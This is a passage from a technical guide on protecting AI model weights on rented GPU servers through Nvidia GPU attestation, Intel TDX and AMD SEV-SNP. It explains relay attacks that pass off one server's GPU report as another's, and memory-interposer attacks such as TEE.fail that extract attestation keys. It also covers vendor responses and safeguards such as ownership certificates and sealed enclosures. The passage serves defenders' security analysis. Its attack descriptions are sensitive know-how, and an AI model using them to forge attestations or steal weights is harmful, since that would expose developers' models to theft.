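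The driver and the GPU then open a session using the SPDM protocol. They agree on a shared secret *S* and derive a separate key for each purpose:

k_i = KDF(*S*, label_i)

Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100. Six protect communication with the GPU's control processor and another six with its security processor. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU and have four keys each. CENSUS also counted 44 active keys, in a store with room for 112. The driver and GPU change a counter with every encrypted message, so the operator can't replay an old message.

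The driver and the GPU need encryption keys because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. The operator can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.

Shared memory can also run short. Alibaba Cloud sets aside 6 per cent of an instance's memory, up to 1 GiB, for communication with peripherals. It warns that a confidential instance with eight GPUs may fail to start if the customer attaches several network interfaces or data disks.

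Confidential mode also closes a route that administrators normally use to read a GPU's registers and memory. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading a 16 MB range of register addresses, four bytes at a time. With the mode off, 7.94 per cent of about 4.2 million reads returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02 per cent (1,042 positions) with it on. Nvidia hasn't published what most of these registers do, so an outsider can't tell whether the ones that still return non-zero values are harmless.

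### Checking the GPU's report

Software inside the virtual machine can now verify the GPU:

1. It obtains the GPU's certificate chain but replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, in case the driver supplied a false one.
2. It verifies the chain and asks Nvidia's online service whether any certificate has been revoked. If both checks pass, the chain belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU whose key nobody has reported stolen.
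3. It sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records and its firmware and driver versions. The nonce and signature show that the GPU produced the report in answer to this request.
4. It downloads the matching reference values from Nvidia, in one file for the driver's version and another for the firmware stored on the card. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
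5. It compares the measurements with the reference values. A match shows that the GPU is running firmware and settings that Nvidia approved.
6. The software can then set the GPU to a "ready" state, which allows workloads to run.

Nvidia also reports whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. If Nvidia has put a certificate on hold rather than revoking it permanently, the result includes a warning, and the developer has to decide whether the hold is acceptable.

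Despite their name, the "driver reference values" cover firmware that the driver loads into the GPU. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report doesn't cover the driver itself, which runs on the main processor. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session or the encryption, and only the processor's attestation can rule this out. CENSUS installed its drivers with a script at first boot, after the launch measurement, so the measurement alone wouldn't have covered them. A developer could build the driver into a measured, read-only disk image instead.

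Sources differ on when the GPU makes its session keys available. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases them only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues saw the H100's driver negotiate the keys earlier, before the main control firmware had started. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, may work differently. The H100 accepts work only once its ready state is set, and CENSUS found that the attestation report doesn't include that state. The developer has to trust the measured software in the virtual machine not to set it before attestation succeeds.

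### Releasing the weights

CENSUS used an exchange that would also work for the developer. The developer sends a nonce, and the server creates a key pair and a certificate. The server puts the nonce and the certificate's hash in REPORTDATA, and the processor's quote covers both. After checking the quote, the developer opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server's certificate matches the hash. The server attests its GPU and returns the result over this connection, which the developer also uses to upload its workload.

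CENSUS also compares two ways of storing a disk's decryption key. The developer would need this key if its encrypted weights were already on the server. An external key broker releases the key after each successful attestation, so the developer can refuse the next request. A virtual TPM can instead lock the key to one approved software state. The server can then restart without a network connection, but the developer can't withdraw the key. A developer worried about its provider would probably prefer the broker, although refusing a later request doesn't remove weights already in memory.

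### Who checks the evidence

The steps above use a local verifier. Nvidia also runs the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which receives a GPU's evidence and returns a signed result called a token. Intel's own service, Intel Trust Authority, offers composite attestation, in which it verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and puts both results in one token (Intel, 2026).

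| Method | Who checks the GPU | What the developer must additionally trust | Online services needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local verifier in the virtual machine | The customer's software | The integrity of the virtual machine | Nvidia's reference values and revocation checks |
| NRAS | Nvidia | NRAS and its signing key | NRAS |
| Intel composite attestation | Nvidia, through NRAS | Intel's service and NRAS | Both |
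| Intel with a local Nvidia verifier | Intel's service | Intel's service | Intel's service, plus Nvidia's reference values and revocation checks |

A local verifier avoids relying on one online service that could fail or be taken over by an attacker, though Nvidia still supplies the GPU's certificates and reference values. A developer that receives the raw GPU report could also run the verifier on its own computers and so depend less on software in the rented server.

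Intel is in a similar position with TDX. CENSUS concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's quotes, so it could re-sign a tampered quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but even a developer who avoids Intel Trust Authority has to trust Intel not to do it.

An attestation service can also have bugs. CENSUS found and reported one in Intel's service, and it advises customers to compare each token with the original quote. When CENSUS tested composite attestation on Google Cloud in April 2025, compatibility problems kept it from working, so CENSUS linked the two checks by hand. By June 2026, Intel supported some cloud providers but didn't name them in its overview.

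In one of Intel's sample tokens, the GPUs pass and the overall GPU result is "true", but the processor's status in the same token is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories. A developer whose policy checked only the GPU result would send its weights to a processor with outdated protection. The sample token also expires after five minutes, while the weights may stay on the server for months, so the developer should repeat the checks regularly, as Nvidia recommends.

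### Two valid reports from different machines

A quote from a processor *P* and a report from a GPU *G* can both be valid even if the two chips are in different buildings:

Valid(Q_P) ∧ Valid(Q_G) ⇏ Connected(*P*, *G*)

Suppose the provider runs the developer's virtual machine on a server whose GPUs have confidential mode switched off. Modified software in the virtual machine forwards each GPU challenge to eight properly configured H100s in another server. Those GPUs return fresh reports with approved measurements, and the processor signs a quote that accurately reports the virtual machine's measurements. If the developer verifies all the signatures but doesn't compare the virtual machine's measurements with reference values, it releases the key. The weights then go to the unprotected GPUs, where the provider can read them.

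This is another cuckoo attack. A list of the eight GPUs' keys doesn't stop it, because the listed GPUs do respond, but the weights go to different GPUs.

Composite attestation doesn't solve this by itself, because Intel collects the processor's and GPU's evidence independently before combining the results. Intel's documentation allows the GPU's server to be "local or remote". Intel's signature on the token shows that Intel received both sets of evidence and that both passed.

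The SPDM session connects the two chips. In SPDM's usual key exchange, the GPU signs its part with a certified key, so the driver can verify which GPU it shares the secret with. The operator can relay the session's messages but can't read them or substitute another GPU. If the driver sends the weights only through this session, they can reach only that GPU.

A remote developer doesn't take part in the session, however, and has to infer from the processor's quote that it exists. The quote shows which software started. The developer knows from examining that software that it opens a session, checks the GPU and stops if anything is wrong, and so concludes that the GPU in the report is the one in use. If the measurements leave out the driver or the program that checks the GPU, the developer can't be sure the software does this, and the inference fails.

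The virtual machine could also put a hash of the GPU's report in its own quote:

REPORTDATA = H(*N* ∥ *K* ∥ Q_G)

*N* is the developer's nonce and *K* is the server's public key. Hashing the GPU report would prevent anyone outside the virtual machine from substituting a different one later. But modified software could hash a report fetched from another server, so the developer must still check the measurements.

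In CENSUS's exchange, the server generated the GPU's nonce, so the developer also had to trust the measured server software to ensure that the GPU's report was fresh. If the GPU's nonce were derived from the developer's own, the developer could check the report's freshness directly.

Standards bodies and Nvidia engineers treat binding the processor to the GPU as unfinished work. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a common format for the results of checking Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs together on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It calls for a cryptographic link between the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs before anyone releases secrets. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, write that one remaining challenge is to bind separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

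Even a sound binding wouldn't reveal the GPU's location. The operator could in principle extend the connection between processor and GPU without breaking the encryption, and could certainly move the whole server.

### What the operator can still learn or change

Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Most routes protected the contents but left some of the surrounding information unprotected. For example, the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor are encrypted, but the headers that mark their position in the queue are readable. An operator could track when commands run, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some by changing the headers.

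The researchers also timed memory transfers. They intercepted 4,394 over the life of one virtual machine and measured transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes. The largest took noticeably longer, so an observer might infer their size from the timing. When the GPU wipes memory that a program has finished with, the operator can't alter the wipe command but could tamper with the signal that reports that the wipe is finished.

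Gu and colleagues didn't demonstrate the theft of any weights, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. But they could inspect the route that carries model weights less than any other, because the CUDA software that controls it is closed-source. They saw that software request encryption keys from the driver but could only infer how it used them.

Start-up checks also cannot show what a program does once it is running. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit for GPU attestation, which confirms only what was loaded. In earlier research it cites, attackers used a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a reserved area of memory) to redirect a program already running on a GPU. An attacker could also make a server run a different approved program from the one intended, such as a model that rarely reports obstacles to a robot.

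WarpGuard, a system by Lindenmeier and colleagues, records which path a program takes through its code on the processor and GPU, and compares it with the permitted paths. They tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and found moderate slowdowns. They assume that the operating system and GPU driver are trustworthy, so WarpGuard wouldn't protect the developer from a provider that controlled either one.

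### Eight GPUs and the links between them

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between them. In an eight-GPU H100 server, this traffic passes through four NVSwitch chips. Software newer than the version Gu and colleagues tested can attach several H100s to one confidential virtual machine in a mode called Protected PCIe. This mode encrypts data between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. An operator who tapped those links could read the data passing between GPUs.

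The switches therefore need checking too, and Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a separate procedure for them in this mode. An optional field in the GPU results identifies the physical connections between each GPU and the switches. A verifier could use it to work out whether the GPUs share the same switches.

Intel accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request. One of its sample policies requires every GPU in the result to pass but doesn't check how many there are, so it would accept a result that covers only seven of a server's eight GPUs. The developer should count the GPUs and compare their identifiers with its own list. In another sample, one GPU's measurements don't match the reference values, and the overall result fails although the other GPU passes. The developer can then reject the whole server or ask the provider to take the failed GPU out of use.

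*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes encrypted NVLink on multi-GPU Blackwell systems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that Blackwell, unlike Hopper, encrypts the GPU's main memory. How much memory encryption matters depends on the attacker. Gu and colleagues note that the memory is in the same package as the GPU, and that opening the package to probe it would risk destroying the chip.

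Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that works as one computer. Nertney and Gilson describe plans to attest its GPUs, processors and switches as a single system, and mention extending attestation to fleet monitoring. If every pair of GPUs needed its own key, as in the scheme that Gu and colleagues outline for encrypted transfers between GPUs, *n* GPUs would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or 28 for eight GPUs and 2,556 for 72. Nvidia may well use a different scheme in the rack.

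Failures also become more common as more GPUs are checked together. If each GPU independently had a 99 per cent chance of running approved firmware, all eight in a server would pass about 92 per cent of the time, but all 72 in a rack only about 48 per cent. Providers might then press developers to accept exceptions, any of which an attacker could exploit.

### Device assignment with TDISP

The staging buffer adds delay and requires programmers to decide which data to encrypt. Newer standards would let a GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves a virtual machine. SPDM authenticates the device, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link between the device and the processor.

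Gu and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The host asks to assign the GPU to the virtual machine and contacts a security manager inside the GPU.
2. A trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements.
3. It passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the processor allows that GPU to use the private memory and blocks other devices.

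Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both could strengthen the binding because the processor's trusted hardware and firmware, rather than the driver, would enforce the connection. The remote developer would still need proof that this had happened, either in the processor's quote or from measured software that checks it.

### Available and announced

The first version to ship supported one H100 per confidential virtual machine. Nvidia lists this configuration in the release notes for its R580 software, along with new support for a single RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that in September 2025 the H100 was in production use at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, but no cloud provider offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode. By June 2026, Intel's service supported the B200, another Blackwell chip, and Red Hat (2026) described confidential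 computing as available on Hopper and Blackwell and planned for Rubin.

| Arrangement | Status by mid-2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU | Available | Data passes through a staging buffer |
| Several Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode | Available | NVLink is unencrypted |
| Blackwell with encrypted NVLink | Available, though not necessarily from every provider | Data between processor and GPU still uses a staging buffer |
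| TDISP and PCIe link encryption | Partial support in Linux | Nvidia's 590 driver doesn't use them for Hopper or Blackwell |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 attested as one system | Announced | Binding the components remains an open problem |

Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and kernel developers plan to add more. A provider that advertises "TDISP-ready" servers may therefore have hardware that supports TDISP but no software that uses it. To check, the developer can ask which driver the server runs and request a sample attestation result.

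### Other accelerators

*Confidential LLM Inference* describes Nvidia's accelerator-based trusted execution environment as the only one entering large-scale use in 2025. AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips may still support attestation, since that description concerns only deployment. AMD's and Google's virtual machine reports don't show whether they do, because those reports cover the processor and its software, not the accelerator. A developer offered one of these accelerators should ask for a signed report from the accelerator itself, and for the root certificate and reference values needed to check it.

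Nvidia introduced the on-chip root of trust and measured boot with Hopper. A reply in an undated forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, describes SPDM on the earlier Ampere generation as more of a proof of concept and concludes that attestation was "effectively just Hopper". The reply predates Blackwell support. On that account, neither the Ampere-based A100 nor older Turing GPUs offer production attestation. Nvidia's verification software still lists Ampere as a recognised architecture, but this doesn't mean that an A100 in a rented server can produce a usable report.

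Researchers have proposed designs that depend less on the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues criticize Blackwell for relying on the processor's trusted execution environment to isolate its memory and verify code. They want accelerators to do both themselves. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips that doesn't require trusting the processor. In this design, the accelerator controls access to its own memory and attests to the sequence of tasks it runs.

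The argument for an independent accelerator is that without one, anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also gains control of the GPU, and Gu and colleagues cite many flaws in AMD's and Intel's protections. An independent accelerator would also make the binding problem easier, because the developer could encrypt the weights directly for the accelerator that signed the report. But accelerators take years to design, and a developer renting a server today can't add this feature to an H100. The developer can check the processor's security advisories each time before releasing the key, and refuse a server whose firmware is out of date.

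## When attestation keys are extracted from working hardware

The developer can avoid servers with outdated firmware by checking security advisories, but attestation keys can also be extracted from up-to-date servers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025 that they had done this with an Intel server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers could then sign any attestation report they wanted for software running with no protection.

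### Why one key is enough

The hardware in a protected server refuses to sign false measurements, but an operator with a copy of its private key, *sk*, can answer the developer's nonce *N* without using the hardware:

σ* = Sign(*sk*, *N* ∥ *M** ∥ *K**)

Here *M** is a set of measurements copied from the published reference values, and *K** is a public key made on an ordinary computer. The nonce is fresh, the measurements match and the certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's root, so the developer encrypts the decryption key for *K**. The operator, who holds the matching private key, can then read the weights.

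Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key for each processor, and that key certifies a second key, which signs the quotes. An attacker who extracts the first key can certify any number of second keys and sign quotes for any number of computers. These quotes would all appear to come from the same processor, so a verifier that kept records might notice that processor appearing in too many places. However, a verifier that accepts any genuine processor has little reason to keep such records.

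The operator is the main threat because the memory attacks described below involve opening the server, and most also require control of its operating system. The operator already has access to the server and control of it, while an outsider would have to break into the building and take over the machine. The operator may not need to touch the rented server, because it could buy a similar one second-hand, spend weeks extracting the key and use it later. If the developer accepts only one listed processor, the operator has to attack that one, which is also in its building.

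### Attacks on server memory

A processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules, which are separate circuit boards plugged into the motherboard. It encrypts protected data on the way out, but current server processors do so deterministically:

*c* = Enc_k(*a*, *m*)

If the processor writes the same value to the same memory address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Someone watching the connection between the processor and memory can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see when a value repeats. With enough known values for comparison, they can work out a private key from the memory traffic while the processor is using the key.

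Intel's protection for desktop processors avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. Intel discontinued that protection partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). Chuang and colleagues add that the weaker encryption helped Intel increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

BadRAM, published in December 2024, uses a memory module that gives the processor a false size at start-up, as SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections* explains. Two addresses then lead to the same memory, so an attacker can use one to reach data that the processor protects under the other. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, put the total cost at about $10 and needed access to the module only once. Intel and AMD now check for duplicate addresses at start-up.

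The same research group got past that check with Battering RAM, which creates the duplicates after start-up. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The Belgian university KU Leuven puts the cost at less than 50 euros.

WireTap and TEE.fail also use interposers, but only to observe memory traffic. WireTap targeted SGX, an older Intel system that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX still matters for newer servers because the Intel programs that sign TDX quotes run inside it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and was available second-hand. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the current generation of server memory, at a similar cost.

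| Attack | Processors | Equipment and access | What researchers obtained | What an operator could forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD with SEV-SNP | About $10; one-time access to a memory module | A way around the memory protection | A clean report for an altered virtual machine |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel with SGX and AMD with SEV-SNP, using DDR4 | Under €50; access to the motherboard | Intel's provisioning key; a way around AMD's attestation | SGX quotes; clean AMD reports for altered virtual machines |
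| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel with SGX, using DDR4 | Under $1,000; access to a running server | The SGX attestation key | SGX quotes |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel with SGX or TDX and AMD with SEV-SNP, using DDR5 | Under $1,000; access to a running server | Intel's provisioning key; on AMD, a key belonging to software in the virtual machine | SGX and TDX quotes; on AMD, signatures by that software |

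Chuang and colleagues carried out TEE.fail with only tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records electrical signals). An earlier published estimate had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, so defenders could argue that only a well-funded laboratory would try. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes three minutes for the attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15. Either would fit into a maintenance visit, though learning the technique and preparing the equipment would take much longer.

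The result on AMD differed from the one on Intel. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not extract AMD's attestation key from memory. Exposure of the signing key could be just as bad for the developer. If the server uses such a key to identify itself on the encrypted connection, an operator who copies it can pose as the server while the genuine processor supplies a truthful report.

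Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of an EPYC Milan processor, from AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. Then in August, AMD disclosed in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) that an attacker with physical access might be able to run their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that signs SEV-SNP reports. The flaw affects four EPYC series, from Milan to the 9005. AMD doesn't say whether the attacker could extract a key.

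### Borrowing another computer's GPU report

These attacks worked without extracting a key from a GPU, because the developer relies on the processor's quote to confirm that the GPU in the report is the one receiving the weights. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX quote with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. This let two applications, a notebook-hosting tool and a front end for a language model, pass Nvidia's attestation while running without any hardware protection.

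The same could happen with the rented server. The eight listed H100s could answer every challenge accurately while the weights went to unprotected GPUs or to a disk.

An operator with the extracted key can forge the measurements, so comparing them with reference values would expose such a relay only on an uncompromised processor. The operator can also put a hash of the GPU report into the forged quote.

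Extracting a key from one machine does more damage when many machines share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain that ran private computations inside SGX, gave all its validating computers the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one computer's protected software and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A developer that sends the same weights to 50 servers faces a similar risk, because the operator needs to compromise only one server to obtain them.

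### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD both consider attacks with an interposer out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel accepts that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but does not change its earlier position. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, AMD says it plans no mitigations. It says the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

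The exclusion doesn't cover every physical attack. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, distinguish passive attacks from active ones. Memory encryption is meant to protect against someone who removes a module and reads it elsewhere, but not against someone who tampers with the module's connection while the server runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, puts voltage manipulation and opening the chip's package in the same excluded group.

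AMD doesn't always apply the exclusion strictly. It added a check against BadRAM and issued firmware against the August 2026 attack, even though it described that attack as outside its threat model. The reason may be mostly practical, since firmware could address both problems. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors by updating their microcode (the processor's internal instructions).

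AMD's reply to the Milan attack is less convincing. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that its 2021 firmware already prevents, and Shen and Qin print a response in which AMD says it considers no further action necessary. But a hostile operator can reinstall the vulnerable firmware, extract the secret, and then sign reports that list the latest version. The attack also falls within the usual threat model, which assumes that the operator controls the server's software.

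### Three kinds of operator

Whether the manufacturers' exclusion is reasonable depends on who could open the server, and in a large cloud provider's data centre it mostly is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. An employee with an interposer would have to get it past the guards, fit it to the right server and remove it again, probably with help from colleagues. Rezabek and colleagues also argue that a cloud provider that attacked its own customers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for most customers' data, but the weights of a leading model may be worth more to a thief than the data these authors had in mind.

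The guards protect the developer only if the server is actually in the building they guard. According to the same essay, Google's TDX and SEV-SNP attestation contained no signed statement that the machine was Google's, so the author could run Google's published firmware at home and produce reports that looked the same. The essay is undated and mentions that Google was working on the problem. Guards wouldn't stop the Milan attack either, since an administrator could carry it out from a desk.

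For a small provider, excluding physical attacks removes the protection that the developer most needs. The owner may be the only person who controls access to the servers, and one engineer could take a server home for the weekend. The equipment costs under $1,000, which is little to spend to copy a valuable model. The provider may well be honest, but the attestation doesn't establish this, because a report from its server looks the same as one made with an extracted key.

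After TEE.fail, the company Secret Labs defended its services by saying that outsiders would gain nothing from the attack unless they also redirected users' traffic to a fraudulent server. This is a fair point about outsiders, but it doesn't apply to the operator, who already controls the traffic.

A hostile state can order a data centre's guards to step aside, send in its own engineers, forbid the provider to tell anyone and take as long as it likes. A threat model that excludes physical access therefore leaves out the very attack such a state could carry out. The essay points out that the U.S. government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each of which can forbid the recipient to disclose it. These letters demand records, so they are evidence that secret orders to companies are routine, but not that any government has ordered a provider to open a server.

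Spreading a model across providers in more countries makes a leak more likely. If ten providers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of extracting a key and copying the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. However, using several providers can help the developer notice if one of them has altered the model, because the developer can compare their answers.

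### Recovering after an extraction

Manufacturers can recover from some extractions by changing the key. AMD derives each processor's attestation key, the VCEK, from a root seed and the firmware's security version. In simplified form, the root seed is s₂₅₅, and the processor calculates the others by hashing downwards:

s_(i−1) = H(s_i)

Version 5 firmware receives the seed s₅. It can calculate s₄ and all earlier seeds, but it can't reverse the hash to find s₆. If attackers exploit a flaw in version 5 and copy its seed, AMD can release version 6. Verifiers then require a report signed with a key derived from s₆, which the attackers don't have. The processor keeps its identity, and the owner doesn't have to replace any hardware.

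Intel's provisioning key also changes with the security level of its firmware. Such updates regularly deal with flaws in the software around the keys. In August 2026, for example, Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) described two vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX module and microcode that updates had already fixed on the affected systems before Intel disclosed them. (Flashbots builds software for the Ethereum blockchain.)

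A firmware update doesn't help if the attackers have the root seed. Shen and Qin obtained this seed from Milan, so they could calculate every s_i and sign for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. They suggest deriving future keys from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, as DICE does. That would make it harder for altered firmware to obtain the keys, but AMD could no longer issue several releases under one version number.

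An update also fails if the weakness remains. If an operator extracts Intel's provisioning key with an interposer and Intel then changes the key, the operator can repeat the attack on the new one, because the memory encryption hasn't changed.

Even a useful update may be hard for a verifier to recognise. AMD's fix for the August 2026 problem didn't change the bootloader's version number on Milan. AMD instead lists a platform information bit, which presumably lets a verifier tell whether a server has the fix. A developer that checks only version numbers might accept an unpatched server.

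Revocation again depends on someone discovering the theft, and monitoring a memory module's traffic leaves no trace in later attestation reports. If the only evidence is a paper showing that a whole generation of processors is vulnerable, the manufacturer would have to revoke all of them, including those in well-guarded buildings. A developer can refuse to trust a whole generation, such as AMD's Milan processors, without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke it.

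| What happened | Firmware update | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| A firmware flaw exposed a key for one version | Helps, if verifiers reject older versions | Usually unnecessary |
| A previous owner extracted an Intel key with an interposer | Helps, because the previous owner no longer has the server | Helps, if someone discovers the theft |
| The current operator extracted an Intel key with an interposer | Doesn't help for long | Removes that processor, but the operator can attack another |
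| Someone extracted a processor's root seed | Doesn't help | Helps, if someone discovers the theft |

A new owner of an Intel server can also do an SGX factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity. The reset invalidates ownership statements for the old identity, so a previous owner can't use an old key to impersonate a machine in the new owner's fleet. It is good practice for providers to reset used servers they buy, but a hostile provider can reset a server and then attack it again.

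### Proof of cloud

The attacks made physical custody of the hardware more important, and several blockchain projects stopped relying on attestation alone. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Phala (2025), whose software Chuang and colleagues had attacked, acknowledged that attestation doesn't prove where a workload runs but also told customers they were fully protected.

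Phala, Secret Labs and others founded the Proof of Cloud consortium, which keeps a register linking processors' permanent identifiers to physical locations. A developer that received a valid quote would look up the processor's identifier and reject the server if it wasn't listed. This stops attackers from using a key extracted from an unlisted machine, because Intel's certificate links the key to that machine.

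Sakurai says registration can involve visits by members, tamper-evident radio tags and a majority vote. But according to the forum essay, only the first of three planned levels was in operation, in which people confirm that a provider controls particular hardware, and checking processors one by one doesn't scale well. A witness can't know whether somebody moved the server after the visit. The developer has to trust the witnesses, the members who vote and the data centre's guards.

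Rezabek and colleagues propose a cryptographic version, which the consortium plans to use for its second level. They combine the processor's quote with a report from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and compare measurements that appear in both. Their prototype ran on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors. AMD's system doesn't yet record enough about later stages of start-up for the same comparison.

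This would stop a small company from claiming that its own machine belongs to Google. But the scheme relies on the data centre as a trusted third party, so it doesn't protect the developer from Google itself. It also adds the TPM as a possible point of failure. Sakurai cites an earlier attack that recovered TPM keys without physical access.

### Ownership statements

In a simpler approach, the organisation that holds the servers signs a list of them. Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The forum essay describes its software as unreleased, but by September 2026 Sakurai could report that Intel supplied it with its attestation tools. Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors:

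1. The organisation checks the manufacturer's certificate or a signed report from a server it holds, and extracts the processor's permanent identifier.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier.
3. The developer later verifies the server's attestation in the usual way.
4. The developer compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the organisation's certificate, and checks that the organisation hasn't revoked the certificate.

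If the organisation sells a server or suspects an attack, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel servers. The Arm test used an emulator because no suitable processor was on sale.

The design assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so it is most useful when the developer trusts one company and deals with another. Suppose a reseller offers eight H100s and says they are in a large cloud provider's data centre. A certificate from the cloud provider would confirm that the processor is one of its own, and a key extracted in the reseller's office wouldn't match it. If the reseller signs the certificate instead, the developer learns only that the reseller says the machine is its own.

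A developer that owns its servers but keeps them in somebody else's building could sign its own list of the servers' processors before shipping them. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar restriction, under which only processors known to be in secure places receive secrets. But the list doesn't protect the developer once the building's operator extracts a key from a listed processor.

### Sealed enclosures and FlexHEG

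The safeguards above depend on someone keeping attackers away from the server. An enclosure could instead make the server harder to open unnoticed. A simple seal or radio tag reveals that someone has opened the case only if an inspector checks it or a working sensor reports it. An attacker using TEE.fail could steal the weights long before the next inspection. A better enclosure would erase the device's keys as soon as someone opened it, as some hardware security modules do.

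An enclosure that erases the keys when opened complicates server repairs. If replacing a failed memory module erases the keys, the server has to enrol again, which gives the operator another opportunity to interfere. If technicians can open the case without erasing the keys, anyone who controls the technicians can too. The enclosure would also have to contain both the processor and its memory, because these attacks exploited the connection between them, which sealing only the GPUs would leave exposed.

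Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put an AI accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a separate security processor, which would check how the accelerator is used and enforce rules that the parties had agreed on. Governments that don't trust each other could in principle examine the same design and rely on the same reports. The proposals rightly treat the hardware's owner as a possible attacker. But a developer can't retrofit this protection to a rented H100 server, and nobody can judge how well an enclosure would resist a state laboratory until independent teams have tried to open one.

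Another line of research would avoid storing keys. The forum essay describes a four-year programme to build chips that regenerate a key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Its author thinks hardware that needs no trusted operator is years away.

| Safeguard | What it adds | Whom or what the developer must newly trust | Against a hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|
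| Register of inspected machines | Links a processor to a known site | Witnesses, voting members and the site's guards | Helps only if the operator can't reach the machine at that site |
| Provider-certified TPM | Links a quote to a provider's hardware | The provider's certificate authority and guards, and the TPM | Doesn't help if the provider is the operator |
| Signed ownership statement | Links a processor to an organisation | The organisation's honesty, signing key and guards | Doesn't help if the operator signs it |
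| Tamper-evident seal | May reveal that someone opened the case | The seal's maker and whoever inspects it | May reveal an attack afterwards |
| Enclosure that erases keys | Makes extraction harder | The enclosure's designer, factory and repair procedure | Helps, as far as the enclosure resists attack |
| FlexHEG | Adds enforceable rules on use | Also the security processor and whoever can change its rules | Intended to help, but unproven |

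For the rented server, an ownership statement from a large cloud provider is probably the most useful of these today. It is easy to check and rules out keys extracted from machines elsewhere. A developer that fears the provider, or the government of the country where the server is located, shouldn't send weights whose theft it couldn't accept.

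## Connecting to a model endpoint that attests itself

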